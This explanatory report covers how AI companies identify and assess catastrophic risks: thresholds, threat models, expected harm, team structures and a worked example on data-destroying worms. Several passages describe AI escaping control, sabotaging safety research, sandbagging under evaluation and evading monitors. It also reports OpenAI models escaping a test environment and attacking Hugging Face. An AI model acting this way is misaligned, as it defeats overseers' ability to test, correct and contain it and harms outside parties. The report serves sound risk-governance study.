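# Extreme risk functions in AI companies: how developers identify and assess rare, catastrophic harms

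## What an extreme risk function is and why its task is hard

An extreme risk function is the part of an AI company that works out whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that cripples essential services, or an AI system escaping human control. Some companies give this job to one team, and others spread it over several. The staff identify the catastrophes worth worrying about, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, and advise the company's leaders on whether to train a model, use it internally or release it. These staff work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

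Most safety work at these companies deals with misuse that happens every day, such as harmful answers, fraud and content about self-harm. The people doing this work can count the bad cases, change a filter and count again. The extreme risk function can't do this because it assesses events that have mostly never happened, such as an engineered pandemic, and it has to assess them before anyone uses the model.

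The idea took its present shape in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by Google DeepMind with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that developers already tested their models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but that very few tests covered extreme harm. They proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do things that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into computer networks or giving usable instructions for a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model is inclined to use such abilities to cause harm. Their rule of thumb was that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its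 own behaviour goes wrong.

The paper also described how a company should use the results. Before a large training run, researchers would test earlier and smaller models for warning signs, and a worrying result would be reason to delay or pause the run. Before release, they would advise for or against releasing the model, or ask for restrictions. They would also assess internal use, since a coding assistant able to plant subtle flaws in software can do damage even if no customer uses it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a developer set up an evaluation function that is independent of the teams building the models and reports directly to the organisation's leaders.

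In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks". Its first list of risks covered persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a month earlier. Such documents, in which a company states which catastrophic risks it tracks and what it will do about them, are generally called safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a safety framework.

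### Where the line for catastrophe lies

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. Shevlane and colleagues suggested tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They also included upheavals that are hard to measure in deaths or dollars, such as the outbreak of a war between states. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms. Its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar figure but gave no number for people harmed, referring only to "many individuals".

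California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, sets a far lower threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The figure of 50 is a legislative choice, not a natural boundary, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft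 with a threshold of more than 100 people.

OpenAI now uses two thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on May 28, 2026 to show how its practices fit laws such as California's, adopts California's threshold of 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage. The document also notes that the company's own *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. If a model acting unsupervised carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property, the damage would be well above California's threshold but far below the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

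Anthropic does not define catastrophic risk with a number. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses the term in what the company calls its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and leaves the statutory definition to separate compliance documents. The report's closest reference point is COVID-19, for which it quotes estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths. For newly invented biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's concern in February was damage "far beyond" that of the pandemic. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had lowered this to consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

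These differences matter when comparing what companies publish. For the same cause, passing California's threshold of more than 50 deaths is at least as likely as passing OpenAI's threshold of thousands, because every event that kills thousands also kills more than 50. Two companies could both call their catastrophic risk "very low" and mean events that differ in size by a factor of a hundred thousand.

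### From a feared event to something testable

No test can measure catastrophe directly, so analysts start from a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to a specific harm and names the actor, the steps and the model's role. In one of Anthropic's threat models, an individual or small group with modest resources wants to commit mass murder. An AI model gives them knowledge that the public internet does not, enough to make a novice as capable as an expert at producing a known biological or chemical weapon.

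The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards. According to a passage quoted by METR, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then identifies the minimal set of abilities a model would need for them. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it gives meaningful help to a person with only basic technical training who is trying to create a known threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. The difference the model makes is called its uplift. The "Critical" threshold covers dangers with no ready precedent, such as a model enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

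A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of the harm, such as filters on what the model will answer, monitoring of users, limits on access, or security against theft of the model. OpenAI's framework requires a model that reaches its High threshold to have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical to have them during development. In the Critical case, the company has committed to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

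All this turns a vague fear into a question that laboratory staff can work on, but it leaves a lot out. If a model crosses a threshold, staff know that it could supply one ingredient of a disaster, but not how likely the disaster is.

### Expected harm

The usual way to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely huge one is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. Its expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 deaths. Another danger has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people, which gives 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000, or 1,000 deaths. The second is ten thousand times less likely and, by this measure, a hundred times worse. With several possible harms, analysts add the products together:

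expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + (p₃ × h₃) + …

where each p is a probability and each h the size of the corresponding harm.

Now suppose that the analysts have misjudged the second danger and that its true probability is one in 100,000, which is nine in a million higher than they estimated. The expected toll rises from 1,000 deaths to 10,000. The same error in the first estimate would change the expected toll by less than a hundredth of a death. When the possible harm is enormous, an error too small to notice in ordinary work can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

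Such errors are easy to make, because a tiny probability is often the product of several larger ones. In Anthropic's threat model for new biological weapons, a well-resourced group must attempt the work and succeed, and then someone must use the weapon or let it escape. The company considers each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely. If, for illustration, each of these three steps has a 1-in-100 chance once the previous one has happened, the sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. It would be hard to defend 1 in 100 over 2 in 100 for any step, but using 2 in 100 for all three raises the probability to eight in a million and multiplies the expected harm by eight.

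Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected harm and sometimes only reasons informally about which threats combine high likelihood with high stakes. Thinking in terms of expected harm also lets the company rank dangers that kill no one directly. One danger it prioritises is sabotage, in which an AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, for example by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage made a later global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm of the sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe.

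A method like this can give too much weight to whichever scenario has the largest imaginable death toll, even if little evidence supports its estimated probability. Anthropic's other criteria for choosing threat models partly guard against this. The company looks for a clear role for AI beyond what other technologies already make possible, and it gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. Most of the disagreement will be about that exception, because the historical record cannot show whether AI will change the pattern.

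Expected harm also depends on whose contribution is counted. Marginal risk is what one company's models add to the risk that other developers already pose. Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, is the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If five companies sell equally capable and equally poorly guarded models, an attacker turned away by one can go to the other four. The marginal risk from each company is then close to zero, and each could truthfully report this even while the absolute risk stayed high.

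Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to reducing absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the ground that a lone pause could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. If the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals.

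### Why the data are scarce

Extreme risk staff lack the kind of records that insurers use to price house fires, and the way companies choose which dangers to study makes this almost inevitable. A danger qualifies for the categories that OpenAI tracks most closely only if it is "net new", meaning that the outcome was not possible at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also cause harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger with a long statistical history would fail the first condition, and the second rules out learning from early cases. OpenAI accepts that it may therefore need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

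Records of related attacks help only a little. Anthropic observes that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties. Those attackers had no capable AI model to help them, and the threat model is about attackers who have one.

AI models and company policies also keep changing. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it could release better models more often than ever before, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A year without incident with one model is only partial evidence about its successor. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with the older model to offer some reassurance, but this argument is weaker when the jump in ability is larger. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top on most tasks in one of Anthropic's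 suites of AI research problems. This is called saturation, meaning that a test no longer distinguishes between strong models. In a February policy note, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Even a single model becomes more capable over time, because users find better prompts and connect it to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model may be able to do.

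Adversaries also make these risks hard to estimate. Past attacks are a less reliable guide than past floods, because attackers respond to safeguards by looking for whatever route is left open. A defence that has held for six months may have held only because nobody had yet found a way round it. Anthropic declines to guarantee that its protections will always suffice, citing "continually adaptive attackers". It also worries that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI has a research category for this problem called sandbagging, where a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions.

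Finally, many of the factors that determine whether a model's help ends in mass death lie outside the company. They include how many people want to try, what equipment they can get, whether the police notice and how well hospitals cope. Causing harm on this scale is hard, and Shevlane and colleagues remark that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it. A developer can read its own usage logs but has little information about these outside factors. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

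The staff have no record of disasters to work from, so they combine several kinds of indirect evidence. Threat models describe how a harm could come about, and controlled tests measure whether a model can perform the steps or give people uplift in performing them. Statistical methods bound the possible rate of events that nobody has yet observed. Specialists estimate probabilities for what can't be measured, and some analysts use those estimates in numerical models. Incidents and near misses show which parts of a feared sequence have already occurred. Outside evaluations and comparisons between companies help check a developer's own account. A risk report is the document in which a developer uses all of this evidence to argue for a rating. These kinds of evidence differ considerably in what they can establish, and sometimes a test can help rule out a danger but can't confirm it. OpenAI says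 that some of its automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not prove that it has.

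## The teams, their authority and their relation to everyday safety work

OpenAI set up a named team to look for catastrophic risks. Anthropic divides the job between a research team and a formal review procedure, and Google DeepMind has more than one research group working on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their decision procedures. At both companies, the staff who test a model advise on its release, and executives decide.

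### OpenAI's testers, advisers and executives

Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* that OpenAI wanted its Preparedness team, founded that year, to replace hypothetical scenarios of catastrophe with measurements and forecasts. Besides its four listed subjects, the team worked separately on "unknown unknowns", dangers that the company did not yet know it should track.

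OpenAI's first framework made the team responsible for designing and running the tests, keeping a scorecard that rated each danger from low to critical, forecasting how the ratings might change, and arguing for new categories when it found new dangers. The team was to report every month to the executives, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The framework also called for a safety drill at least once a year to practise the company's response to a fast-moving danger, including under pressure from its own business and culture. In 2025 OpenAI gave the drills lower priority in favour of continuously testing its safeguards.

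The 2025 framework describes the path to a release in more detail. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or red teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes other conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board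 can reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's executives appoint its members and chair, and the chair settles any disagreement within the group. Executives can also decide without consulting the group, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The company documents its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive details. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. Under its May 2026 governance document, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning.

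These rights are less useful if staff can't tell what the company is doing. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. This is one anonymous account, but the framework does leave some of this unclear because it doesn't name the members of the advisory group.

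### Anthropic's red team and review procedure

Anthropic's best-known group in this field is the Frontier Red Team. The company's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* describes it as a technical research team within the Policy organisation. In 2026 the team is focusing on self-improving, highly autonomous AI systems, especially those that can affect physical equipment as well as computers.

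The researcher hired for the advertised post would work less than colleagues do on acute catastrophic risks and more on dangers that build up as companies and governments come to depend on AI. Sample projects include running a small business entirely with an AI model and then looking for real businesses of the same kind, and finding signs that someone is using models to expand a movement built on social control. The findings are meant to shape decisions about products, safeguards and training, but the advertisement does not give the team a right to block those decisions.

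The formal authority comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the February 2026 version, internal specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. Separate internal reviewers then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models. They then send the report, their decision and the internal reviewers' comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

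Anthropic's reviewers have no veto either, but the board receives their criticism in writing, whether or not the executives agree with it. This is a useful protection because an executive who overrules a reviewer knows that the directors can read the objection.

The Responsible Scaling Officer holds a lot of power. The same person approves development and release decisions, checks major contracts, oversees the allocation of resources and receives reports that the company has broken its own policy. Anthropic has tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Staff can report anonymously and can go to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If a complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all such reports, including unfounded ones.

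Staff with ordinary clearance can also read the full risk report, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the risk judgements were right.

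### Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI

Google DeepMind's groups differ mainly in how far ahead they look. One works on frontier safety risk assessment. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) describes a job identifying how models could cause harm, in areas including loss of control, automated AI research, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The engineer would also develop ways to measure risk before and after safeguards are applied, using forecasts and scenarios.

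The AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on more distant dangers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, the team aims to reduce existential risks and deals with more severe harms, from more advanced AI, than the rest of the company does. Its researchers work on making future models pursue the goals their developers intend, and on containing deployed models that don't. The second kind of work, called AI control, includes monitoring a model's written reasoning and preparing for when that reasoning is no longer readable. Farquhar and Shah expect safety to depend on these control measures in the near future.

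The team chooses much of its work by arguing about what future systems will be like, because it expects that much of what researchers learn from today's models won't apply to them. Farquhar and Shah say this has probably made the team late to useful work on present models. They also write that any member can raise an objection and will get a hearing, though this describes the culture of only one team. Neither their post nor the risk-assessment advertisement names the person who decides on a release or explains how a researcher could contest the decision.

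Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division that trains the company's own models, has a Futures team with a sub-team for frontier risk and alignment. The job posting *Member of Futures Team (Frontier Risk & Alignment)* describes a role leading and publishing research and helping to define how models should behave. The research informs technical testing, judgements about whether a model is ready for release, and the company's governance framework. Other teams do the red teaming and security work.

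Microsoft's published framework gives little idea of who could stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents against standard risk-management practice, gave it zero both for having a central risk function and for having designated people who can advise and challenge management. The framework scored 25% for reporting risk to senior management and the board, because it sends the results of capability assessments to the executives in charge of AI governance. These scores rate only the document, and a company may have staff who challenge management without mentioning them in its framework, but outsiders then have no way to check whether such staff exist.

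### How everyday safety work differs

In an update published for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described how it divided work on catastrophic risks from other safety work. The Preparedness team identified, forecast and quantified potential catastrophic risks. Safety and alignment researchers worked on making models reliable and faithful to human intent. Platform safety teams wrote and enforced the rules for users, monitored how people used the models, and shared what they learned with the other safety teams.

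Platform safety staff see new cases constantly. OpenAI learns of possible safety incidents from automated monitors, support tickets, user reports, its own employees, regulators and the press. Users complain within hours if a new filter blocks too many innocent questions, and victims emerge if it misses a common kind of fraud. Staff can measure their success by how much abuse they catch, how many innocent users they block by mistake and how fast they respond.

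Preparedness staff have no such counts, so they have to check the quality of their work instead. They can ask whether their tests would have detected a dangerous ability, whether outside experts find the threat model convincing, and whether red-teamers made a serious attempt to get through the safeguards and failed.

The skills and deadlines also differ. Monitoring needs investigators, policy specialists and people on call, and their deadlines depend on the incidents. OpenAI judges this work partly by how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Extreme risk teams hire research engineers and specialists in subjects such as biosecurity. Google DeepMind asks for five years of experience with deep learning or large models. The main deadline for extreme risk teams is the launch, because a finding after release may be too late.

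Much of OpenAI's early safety work relied on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models, watching what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. In his Senate statement, Mądry credited this approach with much of the company's understanding of AI safety. It works for frequent, repairable harms but is very poorly suited to an engineered pandemic, because the first failure could be the catastrophe that the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

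Extreme risk work and everyday safety work use many of the same tools. OpenAI's planned defences against biological misuse include training the model to refuse, scanning requests and answers with other models, having people review suspicious cases, and banning accounts, all of which a fraud team would also use. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons combine filters with access rules for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and intelligence about attackers. In 2023 OpenAI planned for Preparedness to build monitoring systems with the Safety Systems team, so that real misuse would inform the tests.

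Everyday safety work and extreme risk work may use the same tools, but extreme risks require a lower failure rate. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a hundred. It would let through 1,000 of 100,000 fraud attempts, and the company could count the losses and improve the filter. It would also let through two of 200 serious attempts to get help with a dangerous pathogen, and either might be enough to cause a catastrophe. So a filter with an excellent record in everyday use may still be inadequate for extreme risks, and staff have to show this by attacking it themselves.

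Some dangers move between extreme risk work and everyday safety work. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated persuasion, including political persuasion, as a possible catastrophic risk. In 2025 the company removed it from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to rules for model behaviour, bans on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI included harmful manipulation again in its 2026 governance document, where it argues that monitoring after release will often handle it better than tests before release. Google DeepMind's risk assessors also list it. Manipulation is hard to assign to either kind of work because it can consist of many small harms that staff can observe one by one, but that might add up to something as large as a stolen election.

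Extreme risk work also competes with everyday safety work, and with the rest of the company, for people and time. A specialist who is reviewing suspicious biology accounts has less time to design the next biological test. Anthropic has admitted that the aims in its safety roadmap can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and may require sacrifices from several parts of the company. Its first policy required a full assessment every three months, but the company changed this to six after finding that the shorter interval pushed teams into running frequent tests that took time from other work. In its advertisement, Google DeepMind asks the risk assessor to choose projects by how much they would reveal for the computing power and time available.

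Faster releases make this harder. In April 2025 Obsolete relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson replied that its practices were still "really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair. OpenAI's framework from that month put more weight on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, with occasional slower investigations to check that those tests were sound. This is a sensible use of scarce specialists, but it means that for some releases nobody carries out the slower investigation, and the decision rests on automated tests that experts checked for an earlier model.

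### Preparedness from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its extreme risk function several times. In July 2024 it moved Mądry from Preparedness to work on AI reasoning, without a public announcement. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness, and Tejal Patwardhan ran it day to day. An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

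Candela left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had by then spread preparedness work across several teams and brought all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. The framework OpenAI published that April is consistent with this, since it lists responsibilities for the advisory group, the executives and the board, but not for a Preparedness team.

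By the end of 2025, OpenAI wanted a single leader again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported the search on December 28. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead a "small, high-impact team" within Safety Systems and be directly responsible for capability tests, threat models and safeguards from start to finish. The new head was to make sure that test results directly informed launch decisions, and to produce high-quality work "on tight timelines". In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role.

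In July, OpenAI also merged its safety organisation into research, saying this would give safety staff a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches, according to TNW, a technology news site. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that his teams would come under Mia Glaese, a vice-president and the head of alignment, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. Agarwal left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

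In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had assigned biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. It also reported that Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

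On August 18, OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. TNW added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

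The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that responsibility is divided by subject among senior staff, but they disagree on whether that arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI's statement names Jain as head of safety but nobody as head of Preparedness, a post the company had advertised eight months earlier. OpenAI had spread the work across several teams once before, by April 2025, and then looked for someone to pull it together. Neither account shows that the company stopped any particular test. It evidently kept some ability to act, because TNW reports that in early August it slowed its next model over the model's cyber capabilities. According to TNW, OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

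In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next, and that iterative deployment had become too dangerous for systems this capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him calling for AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. It also quotes his call for new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

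OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) partly supports this reply, reporting one such pause after the Hugging Face attack. But a company that pauses after an emergency can still be careless in its routine launches, which were Robinson's main subject. He was well placed to judge them, but his published argument is about culture and doesn't identify a particular launch at which OpenAI got the risk wrong.

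### A central team or specialists in every team

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on the long experience of industries such as aviation and nuclear power and recommends dividing responsibility for risk among three roles. Each risk would have one owner, who is responsible for managing it. The board would oversee senior management's risk decisions, and independent auditors, shielded from peer pressure, could challenge them.

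OpenAI's arrangement of August 2026 does well on the first of these. A research leader for biological and chemical risks is a clearer owner of those risks than a Head of Preparedness who has to cover every subject. A cyber specialist who works alongside the people training a model can also notice a new ability early and suggest a change while it is still easy to make, whereas an assessor in a separate department may not see the model until the launch date is fixed. TNW says that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason and considered it an improvement.

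The main argument against placing safety specialists inside model development organisations is that they will find it harder to recommend delay when their manager's success depends on a launch, even if nobody openly pressures them. Since July, OpenAI's safety leaders have worked inside the research organisation, whose main product is more capable models. By contrast, Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023 that the evaluation function be independent of the teams that build the models.

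Dividing the work by subject also creates gaps between subjects. OpenAI's framework describes one, in which a model that is very good at hacking and can work for long periods without human direction might get past the company's monitoring. OpenAI would then lose its ability to track all the other risks. A cyber specialist may judge the hacking ability manageable on its own, and a colleague may judge the same of the autonomy, so someone has to consider the two together. The three leaders in OpenAI's August statement match the framework's three most closely tracked categories. The spokesperson named nobody for the problems that the framework lists for further research, such as models that perform differently when they are being tested or that undermine their own safeguards, though other staff may well be working on these. The search for unknown unknowns, which was explicitly assigned to the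 Preparedness team in 2023, is even harder to divide by subject because nobody knows in advance which subjects it will involve.

On paper, OpenAI's advisory group judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and the chief executive decided what to do about it. The reported change to Preparedness did not alter either role. TNW therefore overstates the team's power when it argues that OpenAI has also lost accountability because a named team used to own the judgement that a model was too dangerous. The board may already have lost more when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised directors a monthly report from the Preparedness team. It now promises them a view of the process and the right to demand reports, which is useful only if they know what to ask for.

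Whichever structure a company chooses, someone outside it needs to check the work, and outside checking is the weakest part of the published arrangements. OpenAI's first framework promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results, either by reproducing them or by reviewing the methods. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation when the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing and the evaluation is "available and feasible". Microsoft places its framework under its independent internal audit, an arrangement to which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave half marks. The evaluators could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors examine how well the safeguards work or only whether staff followed the required steps. Anthropic says its annual outside review checks only whether the steps were followed.

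An auditor also needs a standard to check against. The US aviation regulator sets a limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly stated what probability and severity of harm it would tolerate. OpenAI asks its advisory group whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two careful people could disagree about whether the same model meets that test. Without a stated limit, an auditor can establish that the chief executive received the right documents but has little basis for saying the decision was wrong.

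Companies can combine the two structures. Specialists can work alongside the engineers while a small separate group reads all their evidence together, looks for dangers that no single specialty covers and has its own channel to the board. On paper, Anthropic's internal reviewers come closest to such a group, since their comments reach the directors together with the risk report. Their independence depends a good deal on who manages them and who decides on their promotion, which the policy doesn't specify.

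## Threat models, scenarios and the search for unknown dangers

A company can assess only the dangers that somebody has described. A team builds a threat model by narrowing a broad concern, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, until it is specific enough to test.

### From a broad harm to a bottleneck

Threat modelling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how it works at the Forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could help cause it. They can also start with something a model can do, or may soon do, and ask how it could lead to harm through misuse or accident. Teams usually need both approaches, because the first finds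 only disasters that people already fear and the second depends on somebody noticing a new ability.

Next, the analysts work out how the model could lead to the harm. They consult specialists, forecast when models will have the necessary abilities, study comparable technologies and run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how an attack might unfold. The resulting scenario has to be specific enough to test, which "terrorists use AI to make a weapon" is not. The Forum's examples are people with low or moderate skills making a known chemical weapon, and highly skilled people developing a new biological one. These need separate tests because a novice may mostly need clear instructions and help with mistakes, while an expert benefits only from knowledge that experts don't already have.

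In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out each threat model in the same order: the threat, the role of AI, the possible size of the harm, its likelihood, and the reason for giving it priority. Some of the likelihoods are conditional. Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people checked their output closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. A conditional judgement is more useful than a bare "unlikely" because staff can see which changes in the company should make them revise the assessment.

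The most important step on the path to harm is often the bottleneck, where most would-be attackers currently fail. A model that removes the bottleneck could turn many incapable attackers into capable ones, while a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. Once analysts have found the bottleneck, they know which of the model's abilities to test.

### A worked example: worms that destroy data

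A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, develops a threat model for worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt the data they reach. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread in 2017. GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, which plausibly makes them the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

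The attacker in this threat model could be a criminal group or a government's hackers. They find a flaw in widely used software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), build it into a worm and release it. The worm then spreads faster than victims can repair the flaw.

GovAI identifies the main bottleneck as developing an "elite exploit", which works without the victim clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive remote control, and succeeds against software that very many organisations use. The danger is that AI would let a wider range of attackers develop such exploits. Staff at an AI company would therefore test whether a model can find and exploit flaws of this kind, or help a moderately skilled person do so. A model that writes convincing scam emails may lead to a lot of fraud, but that ability doesn't help attackers develop elite exploits.

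GovAI divides the risk into three parts, which are attackers' ability to build a worm, their willingness to release it and the damage it would do. A government with an elite exploit might prefer to keep it for spying, since a worm would reveal the flaw and could spread back to the government's own country. If AI doubled the number of groups able to build a worm, the number of worms released would therefore not necessarily double. The damage depends partly on luck. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental kill switch that stopped the attack after seven hours. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) similarly divides risk into the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm, so that analysts can quantify each.

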